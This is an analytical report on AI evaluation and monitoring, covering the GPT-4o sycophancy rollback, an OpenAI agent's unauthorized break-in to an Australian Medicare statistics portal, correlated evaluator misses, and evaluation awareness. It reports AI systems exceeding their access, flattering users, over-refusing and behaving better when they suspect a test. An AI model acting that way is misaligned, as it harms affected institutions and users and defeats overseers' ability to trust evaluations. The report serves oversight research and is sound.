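OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Over the weekend, staff watched early use and feedback while users widely reported excessive flattery. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), some users said the model had supported outright delusions. By Sunday, about three days after the rollout began, OpenAI knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took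 about 24 hours, so removing the fault took about five days in all.

The public found in a weekend what several kinds of test had missed, which is a fair point in favour of evidence after release. But OpenAI already knew about this kind of failure. Its staff had discussed the risk, its published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were studying related problems. It had no launch test for sycophancy, though, and such a test might well have caught the fault with less trouble than the public did.

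The A/B test is also a problem for this position, because it was evidence from real use and it was misleading. People often enjoy flattery, so a test of what they enjoy won't reveal flattery as a fault. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new reward in training. It thinks those ratings helped make the model more agreeable, so the same kind of feedback probably helped cause the problem and then hide it.

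OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when quantitative results are good, and to give more weight to its expert testers. It also planned to offer some updates first to volunteers in an "alpha" phase. In September 2026, as MTV Uutiset's *Tekoäly karkasi käsistä* (2026) reports, OpenAI cancelled the release of a new version of its Astra model after finding in internal tests that it went beyond its instructions. The cancellation is consistent with the promise about behaviour, but it doesn't show that OpenAI would now stop a launch over flattery, because a model that exceeds its instructions is far more alarming than one that flatters.

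### The Medicare breach of June 2026

Users noticed the GPT-4o fault quickly because it appeared in their own conversations. Faults can take much longer to detect when nobody is looking at what a model does.

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an experimental model to find out how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The model had trouble getting the figures, and early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files to the server. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI has found no evidence that the model accessed anyone's medical records. OpenAI's review also identified activity affecting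 three other Australian agencies, ranging from using an exposed access key to downloading apparently public statistics.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents released in parliament. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI searched the records of billions of earlier training and evaluation runs. Its security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. On 10 September, 29 days later, OpenAI emailed Services Australia at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the message the next afternoon, and word took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

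This breach happened before release, in training and internal evaluation, and better monitoring at that stage could have caught it. But it shows a risk in any plan that depends on finding faults in logs. OpenAI had the records all along, and apparently nobody connected them to a break-in until another incident prompted the company to look. The Australian government didn't detect the breach either, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that an investigation would examine why.

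OpenAI has since apologised. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) lists its changes, which include more network restrictions and monitoring. In November, CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported that the government would require AI companies to report such behaviour immediately. The requirement may take a while to come into force. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), the review behind the announcement only recommends that officials consider time limits for reporting, and sets no rule or start date.

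### Reports from outside researchers

Anyone with an account can test a released model, and some users know things the developer's staff don't. A doctor may spot a dangerous dose, and a Welsh speaker may find that a filter fails in Welsh. Longpre proposes a system of *coordinated flaw disclosure* to make use of such people's knowledge. In this report's terms, it would be external ex-post evaluation by volunteers.

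Software companies already have something similar for security flaws. Researchers who look for them in good faith often have legal protection (a "safe harbor"), there are established platforms for reporting flaws, and companies pay rewards. Google paid about $12 million in one year. When Longpre spoke in April 2025, people who found other kinds of AI flaw had no such legal protection and little prospect of a reward, though OpenAI and Anthropic had started some early bounty programmes. He said people who found a flaw tended to keep quiet, email one company or post it on social media.

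Under his proposal, the finder would fill in a standard form with enough detail for someone else to reproduce the flaw and judge how urgent it is. A coordinator would then pass the report to everyone who could help fix it. A trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on other models, so the report might go to Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and to companies whose products run on their models.

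Volunteers cost little and can find failure modes that are missing from a developer's list. But the developer can't estimate how likely volunteers are to miss something. If no one reports a biological danger in six months, the model may be safe, or nobody qualified may have looked, or someone may have found the danger and kept it secret. So a developer can't use disclosure to bring the probability of a miss below a stated limit. Volunteers also never see models that a company uses only internally, like the one that broke into the Medicare portal.

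Someone also has to read the reports. OpenAI's email to Services Australia was an ordinary flaw report, and it went unread for almost 36 hours in an inbox that staff checked once a day.

### What monitoring can't fix

Monitoring detects harm after it has begun, which is of little use if the harm is permanent. If a developer learns from its logs that someone has used its model to make a pathogen, closing the account won't get rid of the pathogen.

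A developer also can't recall *open weights*, which anyone may download and run, so copies stay in use whatever the developer learns later. Open-weight models are harder to monitor too. A cloud company that runs one still sees some usage data, but Stein and colleagues note that people could run these models on their own machines, where collecting usage data at scale would be difficult.

Privacy limits what developers can look for in the models they host. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends keeping records detailed enough to trace the steps that led to an incident, but also obtaining users' consent or rigorously anonymising the data. These aims can conflict. A user's delusion may build up over weeks of conversation, and a reviewer can't follow it if the developer has removed the information linking those conversations.

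Outsiders also depend on the developer to tell them what its logs contain. OpenAI's first email to Services Australia reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), a fuller account that OpenAI published 18 days later, reported that the model had retrieved credentials. The email may have been an honest mistake, but an agency that relied on it could have left stolen passwords in use. Several laws now require monitoring, but they don't remove this dependence unless someone other than the developer can check the records.

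### When is it acceptable to wait?

No source here gives a rule for deciding which failures a developer may leave until after release, but one can derive a simple version. Suppose the developer is considering one more test before launch. Let

- *p* be the chance that the model has the fault despite earlier tests,
- *c* the chance that the extra test would catch it,
- *h* the harm per day once everyone has the model,
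- *T* the number of days until the developer has found the fault and withdrawn the model,
- *k* the share of the harm that nobody can later put right, and
- *C* the cost of the test, including any delay to the launch.

If the model has the fault, releasing it does lasting harm of *h* × *T* × *k*. The extra test prevents this only when the fault is present and the test catches it. On average, then, waiting costs less than testing when

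*p* × *c* × *h* × *T* × *k* < *C*

Suppose a fault has a 5% chance of being present and would cause $200,000 of irreparable harm a day, and a $100,000 test would catch it 80% of the time (the amounts are invented). If the developer would withdraw the model after five days, as with GPT-4o, the test would save $40,000 on average and isn't worth its price. If the developer needed 54 days just to notice the fault, as with the Medicare breach, the test would save at least $432,000. The test breaks even at 12.5 days, or at 25 days if half the harm is reparable.

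So whether a test before release is necessary can depend on the speed of monitoring. But a developer has to estimate *T* before launch, and its estimate will probably be least accurate for the faults it understands least. The developer could get some evidence by planting harmless examples of bad behaviour in its own logs and timing how long its staff take to find them.

The inequality compares averages, which are a poor guide when one failure could kill thousands of people. A developer should also set a ceiling on the lasting harm (*h* × *T* × *k*) it will risk, however unlikely the fault seems. If a single case would exceed the ceiling, fast detection doesn't help, and the developer needs evidence before release. Open-weight models will often fail this condition too, because *T* is as long as people keep using their copies.

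### Releasing in stages

A developer can reduce the harm per day by giving a model to a few users first. The evidence from these users is ex-post for them, but it arrives before everyone else gets the model. OpenAI's A/B tests and its planned alpha phase both work this way.

A smaller release also produces fewer reports, so the fault takes longer to find. Suppose that a fault would generate 1,000 complaints a day if everyone had the model. Staff recognise the pattern after 500 complaints, then take four days to investigate and withdraw the update. With complaints standing in for harm, and numbers again invented, the result depends on the size of the first stage:

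| Share of users in the first stage | Days until staff recognise the fault | Complaints by then | Complaints in the next four days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 500 | 4,000 | 4,500 |
| 10% | 5 | 500 | 400 | 900 |
| 1% | 50 | 500 | 40 | 540 |

Staff need the same number of complaints to recognise the fault in every row, so the harm before that point is the same. A smaller stage reduces harm only during the four days afterwards. In this example, a 10% stage removes most of the avoidable harm but means waiting a few days, while a 1% stage removes a little more but takes ten times as long to reveal the fault.

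The GPT-4o update had been through a small stage, which failed because OpenAI measured the wrong thing. A short stage can also miss slow effects. OpenAI first explained, in a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Volunteers for an alpha phase may be more experienced and less vulnerable than the average user. A small stage also can't reveal the harm in the hiring example, which appears only once most employers use the same model.

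Rare faults are a problem even when staff measure the right thing. If staff find no dangerous answers in a stage of one million conversations, and would have recognised every one, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about three in a million. At 50 million conversations a day, that allows up to 150 dangerous answers daily. A developer might accept that many cases of flattery, but not of useful help with a pathogen.

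## Do different evaluators miss the same failures?

When a developer combines evaluations to catch seriously harmful failures before release, a second evaluation helps only if it catches failures that the first one misses. The product rule estimates the chance that all the tests miss a failure by multiplying their individual miss probabilities, which assumes that their misses are unrelated. Software engineers have been testing that assumption since the 1980s and have found little support for it. Nobody appears to have tested it properly for AI evaluations.

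### Putting a number on overlap

Suppose two tests each miss a failure with probability *m*. The *correlation* between their misses, *r*, is 0 if a miss by one says nothing about the other, and 1 if they always miss together. Both miss the failure with probability

*m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*)

The first term is the product rule and the second is the correction for shared misses. With *m* at 30%, the correction soon outweighs the product:

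| *r* | Both tests miss | Second test misses, if the first has missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 65% |
| 1 | 30% | 100% |

Rearranging the formula shows that the second test lowers the chance of a miss by *m*(1 − *m*)(1 − *r*). This reduction is half as large as an independent test's when *r* = 0.5, and a fifth as large when *r* = 0.8.

A developer that tolerates a 10% chance that both tests miss a failure could use these two tests only if *r* were below about 0.05. If each test missed 20% of the time instead of 30%, *r* could be as high as 0.375. Improving both tests may well be easier than making them almost independent.

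Correlation matters most when each test rarely misses. Two tests that each miss 1% of the time would both miss the same case once in 10,000 cases if their misses were independent. If their misses had a correlation (*r*) of only 0.1, they would miss the same case about 11 times as often.

### Why separate teams still miss together

One way to make critical software reliable is *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer takes a majority vote on the output. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why this can be less reliable than expected even if the teams never speak to each other. Some inputs are harder to handle than others. If one team's program fails on an input, that input is probably a hard one, so another team's program is more likely to fail on it too.

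In their model, the chance that two programs both fail is the average failure rate squared, plus the variance in difficulty across inputs. Unless every input is equally hard, this variance is positive, and programs written by programmers from the same pool fail together more often than the product rule predicts.

The same reasoning works for evaluators. Suppose half of a model's possible failures are easy to find, and any competent team misses them 10% of the time. The other half are hard, and each team misses them 50% of the time. On average a team misses 30%. Two teams both miss 1% of the easy failures and 25% of the hard ones, which averages 13% rather than 9% and corresponds to an *r* of about 0.19. With more teams, both figures fall, but the product rule understates the chance of a miss by a growing factor:

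| Teams | All miss, by the product rule | All miss, with easy and hard failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 13% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 1.6% |

A sufficient set has to meet its limit for each listed failure mode, so the 13% average is the wrong figure to use. The two teams still miss each hard failure 25% of the time. Getting that below 10% takes four teams, while one team is enough for the easy failures. A developer can see this only if it lists hard and easy failures separately instead of grouping them under "biology".

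Eckhardt and Lee also doubted that a single correlation could describe how programs fail together, because the chance of a shared failure varies with the input. The formula above is exact for two tests, but for three or more, a developer needs to know how difficulty is distributed across the failures.

### Different methods can beat independence

Littlewood and Miller extended this model in 1989 to teams that deliberately use different methods, so that what one team finds hard another may find easy. Suppose a written quiz misses half of the failures 10% of the time and the other half 50% of the time, and a hands-on trial does the reverse. Each misses 30% overall, but both miss any given failure only 5% of the time (0.10 × 0.50), compared with 9% if their misses were independent (0.30 × 0.30). The correlation between their misses is about −0.19.

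In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) concede that programs may be unlikely to fail in such complementary ways in practice. They consider it more plausible that methods of finding faults would do so, and they have data from an experiment on railway signalling.

Psychologists recruited 88 computer science students and trained half to find faults by reading code and half by running tests. Each student examined two signalling programs, each containing eight planted faults of kinds that real contractors had made. After exclusions, 27 code readers and 36 testers remained. Some faults were much harder for one group to find. About 94% of the testers but only 15% of the code readers missed one fault, while 28% of the testers and 81% of the code readers missed another.

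The next table pools the two programs. The correlations in the last column follow from the published figures.

| Pair | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, from the data | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two checkers | 18.1% | 24.4% | 0.26 |
| Two testers | 23.3% | 30.6% | 0.29 |
| One checker and one tester | 20.6% | 18.9% | −0.07 |

Two people using the same method missed the same failures about as often as Eckhardt and Lee predicted, while two people using different methods did so slightly less often than if their misses were independent. The mixed pair beat two checkers even though checkers were the better group. Mixing isn't always better, because two rounds of an excellent method can beat one round of it plus one round of a poor one. Littlewood and colleagues prove that mixing is better when the developer has no reason to prefer a round of one method to a round of the other.

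The experiment had only 16 faults, and students found them. On one of the two programs, the mixed pair did slightly worse than expected if the two missed faults independently. Still, these are the most useful numbers available for choosing evaluations, because they come from people looking for known faults in a single product.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The best-known test of independence involved writing programs rather than checking them. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked alone from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. The experiment produced 27 programs, each of which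 had to pass 200 random test cases before it counted as finished.

Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million further cases and compared the results with those of a program they had good reason to trust. Six of the students' programs never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, when about 126 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed.

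The overlap between particular programs could be much larger. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from Irvine failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would have failed together about two times. They failed together 325 times, although the correlation between their failures was only about 0.2.

Some of the shared errors were misunderstandings of mathematics. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which isn't true on a computer with limited precision. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different ways. Working at different universities didn't prevent programmers from making the same mistakes. Every shared fault that Knight and Leveson identified in their early analysis involved programs from both universities.

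Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked the experiment. They said it was a small class project with casual methods and too little testing, and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They also pointed to a UCLA study in which six teams used six programming languages. Of the 82 faults removed before the programs were accepted, only one pair was identical.

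Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They also argued that counting identical faults is the wrong test, because different mistakes can make programs fail on the same input, and that the UCLA study never tested for independence. They cited a NASA project, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, in which the failures of 20 programs from four universities were also not independent. This is one side's account of the dispute, but the NASA result is hard to dismiss because one of the critics took part in that work.

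Their claim was also narrower than its reputation suggests. They said that independence did not hold for this program, not that redundancy was useless. Voting among three programs reduced the average failure rate from about 1 in 1,400 cases to about 1 in 25,000. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about 1 in a million.

A developer with two evaluators is probably in a similar position. The second evaluator helps, but a safety claim based on multiplying their miss probabilities could be wrong by a factor of ten or more if the tests are very good.

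### When more evidence lowers confidence

A developer's safety claim usually rests on several lines of evidence. Bloomfield and Littlewood's *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* examines whether different lines of evidence can strengthen a claim as different programs can strengthen a system. Littlewood and Wright's *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (2007) works through an idealised case with two lines of evidence, or "legs".

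The claim is that a safety system fails less than once in every 1,000 times it has to act. The first leg of evidence is a set of tests that found no failures, and the second is a proof that the program matches its specification. The tests could mislead if the *oracle*, which decides whether each output is correct, is wrong, and the proof could mislead if the specification is wrong. A wrong specification also makes a wrong oracle more likely, so the two legs share a source of doubt.

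In one plausible example from Littlewood and Wright, adding a second leg to the argument cut the remaining doubt to a third of its earlier level. They are sceptical of claims that two independent legs, each leaving 10% doubt, together leave only 1%. They also found cases in which the second leg fully supported the claim but left an expert less confident than before. They take no position on whether this happens when real experts judge real systems.

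An invented example shows how this could happen. Before testing, an evaluator thinks there is a 90% chance that a model is safe, a 5% chance that it is openly unsafe and a 5% chance that it is unsafe but hides this in tests. In the first test, 95% of safe models pass, as do 30% of openly unsafe ones and all of those that hide it. If the model passes, the evaluator is about 93% confident that it is safe.

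The second test is so strict that 40% of safe models fail it through harmless mistakes. It passes 10% of openly unsafe models and, again, all the hidden ones. When the model passes this test too, the evaluator's confidence falls to about 91%. A flawless record on a test that honest models often fail is a reason to suspect that the model knows what the testers want. An extra pass can therefore lower confidence, but only if safe models pass less often than hidden unsafe ones, which is probably not true of most tests.

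### What AI evaluators have in common

AI evaluators often list ways a model could cause harm, design smaller tasks that stand in for the harmful ones, and try to get the model to do them. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets out the assumptions behind these steps: the list of threats is complete, a model that fails the stand-in task cannot do the real one, and the evaluators draw out what the model can really do. Two organisations that make the same false assumption will miss the same failure, even if their staff work separately.

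Both teams are likely to share the problem of weak elicitation (failing to draw out a model's full ability). If nobody has found the best way to prompt a model for some task, neither team will use it. Barnett and Thiergart think this problem is easier to solve for misuse, because evaluators only have to do better than the people who might misuse the model, and can even have an advantage over them, such as permission to retrain it. For harm that a model might cause by itself, evaluators need to get close to the model's true limit, and it isn't clear how they could show that they had. So *r* is probably higher for this kind of harm than for misuse.

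Evaluators also share materials. An error in the answers to a popular benchmark misleads everyone who uses it. Many evaluators use language models to score their results, and using different models may not do much to prevent shared mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

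Cheaper test-writing could lead more test suites to miss the same failures. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting again with many versions of a program because language models have made programs much cheaper to write. Developers could also have a model write ten test suites. But if one model writes them all, they will probably share its blind spots, and ten suites may catch few more failures than one or two would.

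*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) offers a rough analogy from research on making models safe. It compares seven alignment techniques against seven conditions under which they might fail. Three techniques that developers can apply to today's models with few resources shared five of these conditions, mainly because all three build on the same training process. Two others, which have AI systems debate each other and alter a model's internal representations, had mostly different ones. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on argument rather than measurement. It also explicitly excludes safety evaluations.

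Still, the pattern may also apply to frontier AI evaluations. The easiest evaluations to add are often more prompts sent through the same interface and scored the same way, and these are the most likely to share a weakness with a developer's existing evaluations.

### When the model knows it is a test

A model that recognises tests and behaves better in them could defeat many evaluators at once. Recognising tests is called *evaluation awareness*. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) asked models to tell tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the human comparison group.

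Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 offers some evidence that a model can act differently when it recognises a test, though recognition alone doesn't prove that it will. In about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit, the model said it suspected it was being tested. When researchers suppressed some of the internal signals associated with this suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Apollo Research, an external evaluator, also saw the suspicion in its own tests and could not rule out that it partly explained the model's low rate of deception. Anthropic and Apollo therefore had the same reason to distrust a good result.

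By early 2026, the problem was limiting what outside evaluators could conclude. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo saw so many remarks about being tested in the model's outputs that it doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which it did not have time to develop.

Evaluation awareness sets a floor on the chance that every test misses a fault, however many tests are run. In a made-up example, suppose there is a 10% chance that a model hides a fault from every test, and that otherwise each test independently misses it 20% of the time. One test would then miss the fault 28% of the time, two would both miss it 13.6% of the time, and three would all miss it 10.7% of the time. Twenty tests would still all miss it 10% of the time, even though the correlation between any two of them is only about 0.29.

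More tests of the same sort can't get below the floor. The developer needs evidence that doesn't depend on the model mistaking a test for real use, such as records of ordinary work inside the company, studies of the model's internal workings, or reports from customers. This is a strong argument for combining evidence from different stages and kinds of access rather than adding another outside tester in the last weeks before release.

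### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some external safeguards relaxed. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. They published the results on 27 August.

Anthropic found that o3, a model trained to reason at length, behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models in most of its alignment tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help simulated users with dangerous requests, such as making drugs or planning attacks. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following instructions in the right order of priority but less good at resisting some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's training). In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer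 up to 70% of the questions, which reduced their errors but made them less useful.

Anthropic may have found behaviour that OpenAI missed when it tested GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 before release, or OpenAI may have known about the behaviour and relied on other safeguards to contain it. The exchange also can't give a value for *r*, because nobody knew how many faults both sets of tests missed.

The same limitation applies to other cases in which outsiders reported something the developer had not. For example, METR and Redwood found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, and METR judged that AI had done much to speed up Anthropic's work. These cases suggest that *r* is below 1, but they don't show whether it is nearer 0.2 or 0.8, and the value of a second evaluator depends on that.

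### How to measure the correlation

Comparing the faults two evaluators found gives an estimate of how many they both missed, but the standard method assumes that the evaluators are independent. If one team finds 20 faults, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the method estimates a total of 30 (20 × 15 ÷ 10). The teams found 25 different faults between them, so they seem to have missed five. If both teams tend to find the easy faults, however, their lists overlap more and the estimated total is too low. As a result, evaluators with more blind spots in common look more thorough.

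Planting the faults avoids this problem. In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic did this on a small scale in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and gave it to four teams who didn't know the aim. Three teams found it, but the fourth, which could only send the model requests, did not. This is some evidence that access matters, but we can't tell from a single fault how evaluators' misses overlap.

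A proper measurement would look more like the railway experiment. Researchers would plant perhaps 100 faults in test models, some easy to find and some hard, and send the models to several teams that have no contact with each other. They would record which team found which fault. If each team had one attempt at each fault and the true value of *r* were near zero, 100 faults would be enough to estimate *r* to within about 0.2. Estimating it to within 0.1 would take about 400.

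The most useful experiment would have two organisations each run the same two kinds of test, such as automated prompting and an examination of the model's internal workings. If *r* were high between organisations using the same method and low between methods, a developer would do better to pay for a second method, even from the same organisation. The older experiments hint at this result, since students 3,000 miles apart made the same errors, while checkers and testers in one study made different ones. But neither experiment involved an AI model that might behave differently when tested.

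Some planted faults should therefore be ones that the model hides whenever it suspects a test. Without them, the estimate of *r* would be too low for the failures that worry people most. Planted faults may still differ from natural ones, because designers can only plant faults they have thought of.

Even a good experiment would provide little evidence about very rare misses. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) likewise say in *Modelling software design diversity* that the actual level of dependence is hard to assess. With 100 planted faults, researchers could tell a 10% chance of a joint miss from a 25% chance, but they would need millions of faults to support a claim that the chance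 is one in a million.

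## Does a second evaluator make the first less careful?

The formulas for combining tests, even correlated ones, assume that each test's miss probability stays the same when the developer adds another. But evaluators who know that a second team will test the same model may do less work. Suppose a team working alone misses 30% of faults, but each of two teams testing the same model misses 50%. Even if their misses are independent, the two teams together miss 25%, only slightly less than one team working alone.

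"Dilution of responsibility" can mean this loss of effort before a release, or that nobody is answerable after something goes wrong. Either can happen without the other. Two nurses who sign for the same dose may both be disciplined if it is wrong, yet each may have checked it less carefully because the other was also checking. Two evaluation teams may both work hard, but if nobody settled which one was covering biological risks, each can blame the other for a gap.

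### The volunteer's dilemma

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes a game in which one person's effort is enough to protect a whole group. Suppose a model has a fault and each of *n* checkers can spend effort *c* to look for it. The fault is caught if anyone looks, but if nobody does, each checker suffers a loss *b*, which is larger than *c*. A lone checker will always look, but a checker with colleagues would rather leave it to them.

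If the checkers are alike and can't agree on who will look, the standard prediction is that each looks only some of the time. Let *q* be the chance that a given checker doesn't look. Looking makes a difference only when all the others skip, which happens with probability *q*^(*n*−1). The checkers settle where the cost of looking equals the loss it prevents on average:

*c* = *b* × *q*^(*n*−1)

If looking prevented more than it cost, everyone would look, and *q* would fall. Solving for *q* gives the chance that nobody looks:

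*q*^*n* = (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1))

Suppose the effort of checking is a tenth as bad as the loss it could prevent. With two checkers, each skips 10% of the time and both skip 1% of the time. With ten, each skips 77% of the time and all ten skip about 8% of the time. This happens because each checker is willing to skip only while the chance that all the others skip is 10%, however many others there are. The chance that everyone skips is therefore 10% multiplied by each checker's own chance of skipping, which rises as the group grows.

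Two assumptions do much of the work. One is that a single look always finds the fault, so a second look can add nothing. The other is that every checker suffers the whole loss. The table changes them one at a time, keeping *c*/*b* at 10% when there is one checker. (The second and third columns of results are this report's own extension of the game.)

| Checkers | Fault gets through: perfect checks, full loss for each | Perfect checks, loss split equally | Checks that find 70% of faults, full loss for each |
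|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 2 | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 16% | 5.4% |
| 5 | 5.6% | 42% | 8.8% |
| 10 | 7.7% | 100% | 11.5% |

Splitting the loss among checkers does far more harm than adding checkers. When ten people check, each one's share of the blame doesn't outweigh the effort of checking, so nobody checks. People can therefore stop making an effort because nobody will be answerable for a failure.

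The last column is closer to AI evaluation, where no test finds everything. Two checkers both look every time, because each knows the other might miss the fault. With three, checking starts to slacken, but the third checker still helps. Adding more than three makes the results worse, though even ten checkers do better than one.

The loss *b* also has to account for the chance that the fault exists. If only one model in a hundred has the fault, *b* is a hundredth of the harm the fault would do, and a checker has much less reason to look for it.

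### What people do in experiments

The theory predicts that people in larger groups volunteer less, and that larger groups more often end up with no volunteer. *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found in the laboratory that people in larger groups did volunteer less, but that groups with no volunteer became rarer as group size increased, contrary to the second prediction.

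*Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma* (Guha, 2020) reviews several experiments with similar results. In one, people volunteered 51% of the time in pairs and 26% in groups of six. If they chose independently, nobody volunteered in about 24% of the pairs and 17% of the groups of six. Each person volunteered much less often in the larger groups, but the extra people more than made up for it.

Guha suggests that some people always volunteer because they assume the worst about everyone else. In a worked example where a fifth of people are like this and the others know it, groups of five or more never fail. But if the others are too optimistic, and think a fifth of people are this cautious when only a tenth are, the chance of failure rises from about 1% in pairs to 40% in groups of six. A developer that overestimates how thorough an outside evaluator is could make the same mistake.

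### When does shirking outweigh the extra person?

Evaluators usually choose how hard to look, not whether to look. In the free-riding model in *Redundancy and Reliability*, which builds on Sagan's warning about shirking, each checker can put in more effort to lower their chance of missing the fault. If the fault gets through, every checker bears the full penalty. Adding a checker always makes the others less careful in this model, but the group as a whole may become more or less reliable.

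Which of these happens depends on how quickly the marginal cost of monitoring rises as a checker takes more care. In the model, adding checkers helps only if the *elasticity* of that marginal cost is greater than 1, meaning that when a checker's miss probability falls by 1%, the cost of a further small improvement rises by more than 1%.

Put more simply, the result depends on how much effort it takes to halve the miss probability. If every halving takes the same effort, say from 40% to 20% and then from 20% to 10%, adding people exactly offsets the drop in each person's effort. A second person makes the group more reliable if each halving takes more effort than the last, and less reliable if each takes less. The volunteer's dilemma is the extreme version of the last case, because every percentage point takes the same effort and later halvings cover fewer points.

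For most AI evaluations, the later halvings probably take more work. A team can find the obvious faults by running a standard set of prompts, but finding the rare ones may take weeks of expert work. If so, the model implies that a second evaluator is worth adding, even if the first becomes somewhat less careful as a result. This may not hold for a test that takes little skill, such as checking that a sandbox has no internet connection.

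Ghaffarzadegan shows how much the benefit of adding guards depends on how quickly one assumes each guard's effectiveness falls. In his simulation, having 20% more guards than a site needs cuts each guard's effectiveness to 70%, so the larger force does only 84% as much as the smaller one. Doubling the force brings it to 110%. We would need data from people doing real checks to know whether those numbers are right.

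### Two nurses, one dose

Hospitals have the best data, because many require a second nurse to check a medicine before a patient gets it. *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, a randomised trial published in March 2026, tested this practice with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. Pairs of nurses gave medicines in 41 simulated sessions with planted errors. Each pair worked sometimes with one nurse checking and sometimes with both checking separately.

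| Nurses | Errors found by one nurse | Errors found by two |
|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |
| Five years or more | 63.2% | 82.5% |

The second check helped overall, but the benefit was limited to experienced nurses. The drop among less experienced nurses could easily be due to chance. The trial also measured directly whether the first checker became less careful, by comparing how many errors nurses found when checking alone and when checking first of two. Nurses early in their careers found 26% more errors when checking alone.

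Two nurses found 78% of the errors. They would have found about 89% if each had been as careful as a nurse checking alone and they had missed errors independently. They probably fell short partly because they were less careful when they shared the job, and partly because some errors are hard for any nurse to spot. The second check also added about five minutes for each set of medicines.

In 2016, observers at a children's hospital in Sydney watched nurses give 5,140 doses. The hospital required an independent double check for 3,563 of them, but only 36 got one. For nearly all the rest, one nurse told the other something that could influence the check. Doses that got the required check had about the same error rate as those that didn't (72 and 71 errors per 100 doses).

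The result was better when the second check was optional. Nurses made 29 errors per 100 doses when they chose to have one and 37 when they didn't. They may have asked for a check when they were unsure, which would put it where it was most useful. But this wasn't an experiment, so the two sets of doses may have differed in other ways.

Other results are mixed. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) found that, in a simulation, 33% of pairs caught a dosing error, compared with 9% of single nurses. All the pairs caught a wrong vial, compared with 54% of single nurses. The benefit was clear, but the trial was small, and two-thirds of the pairs still missed the dosing error. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines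 with double checks and 2.98 with single checks. The researchers who made that comparison doubted that so small a difference mattered to patients.

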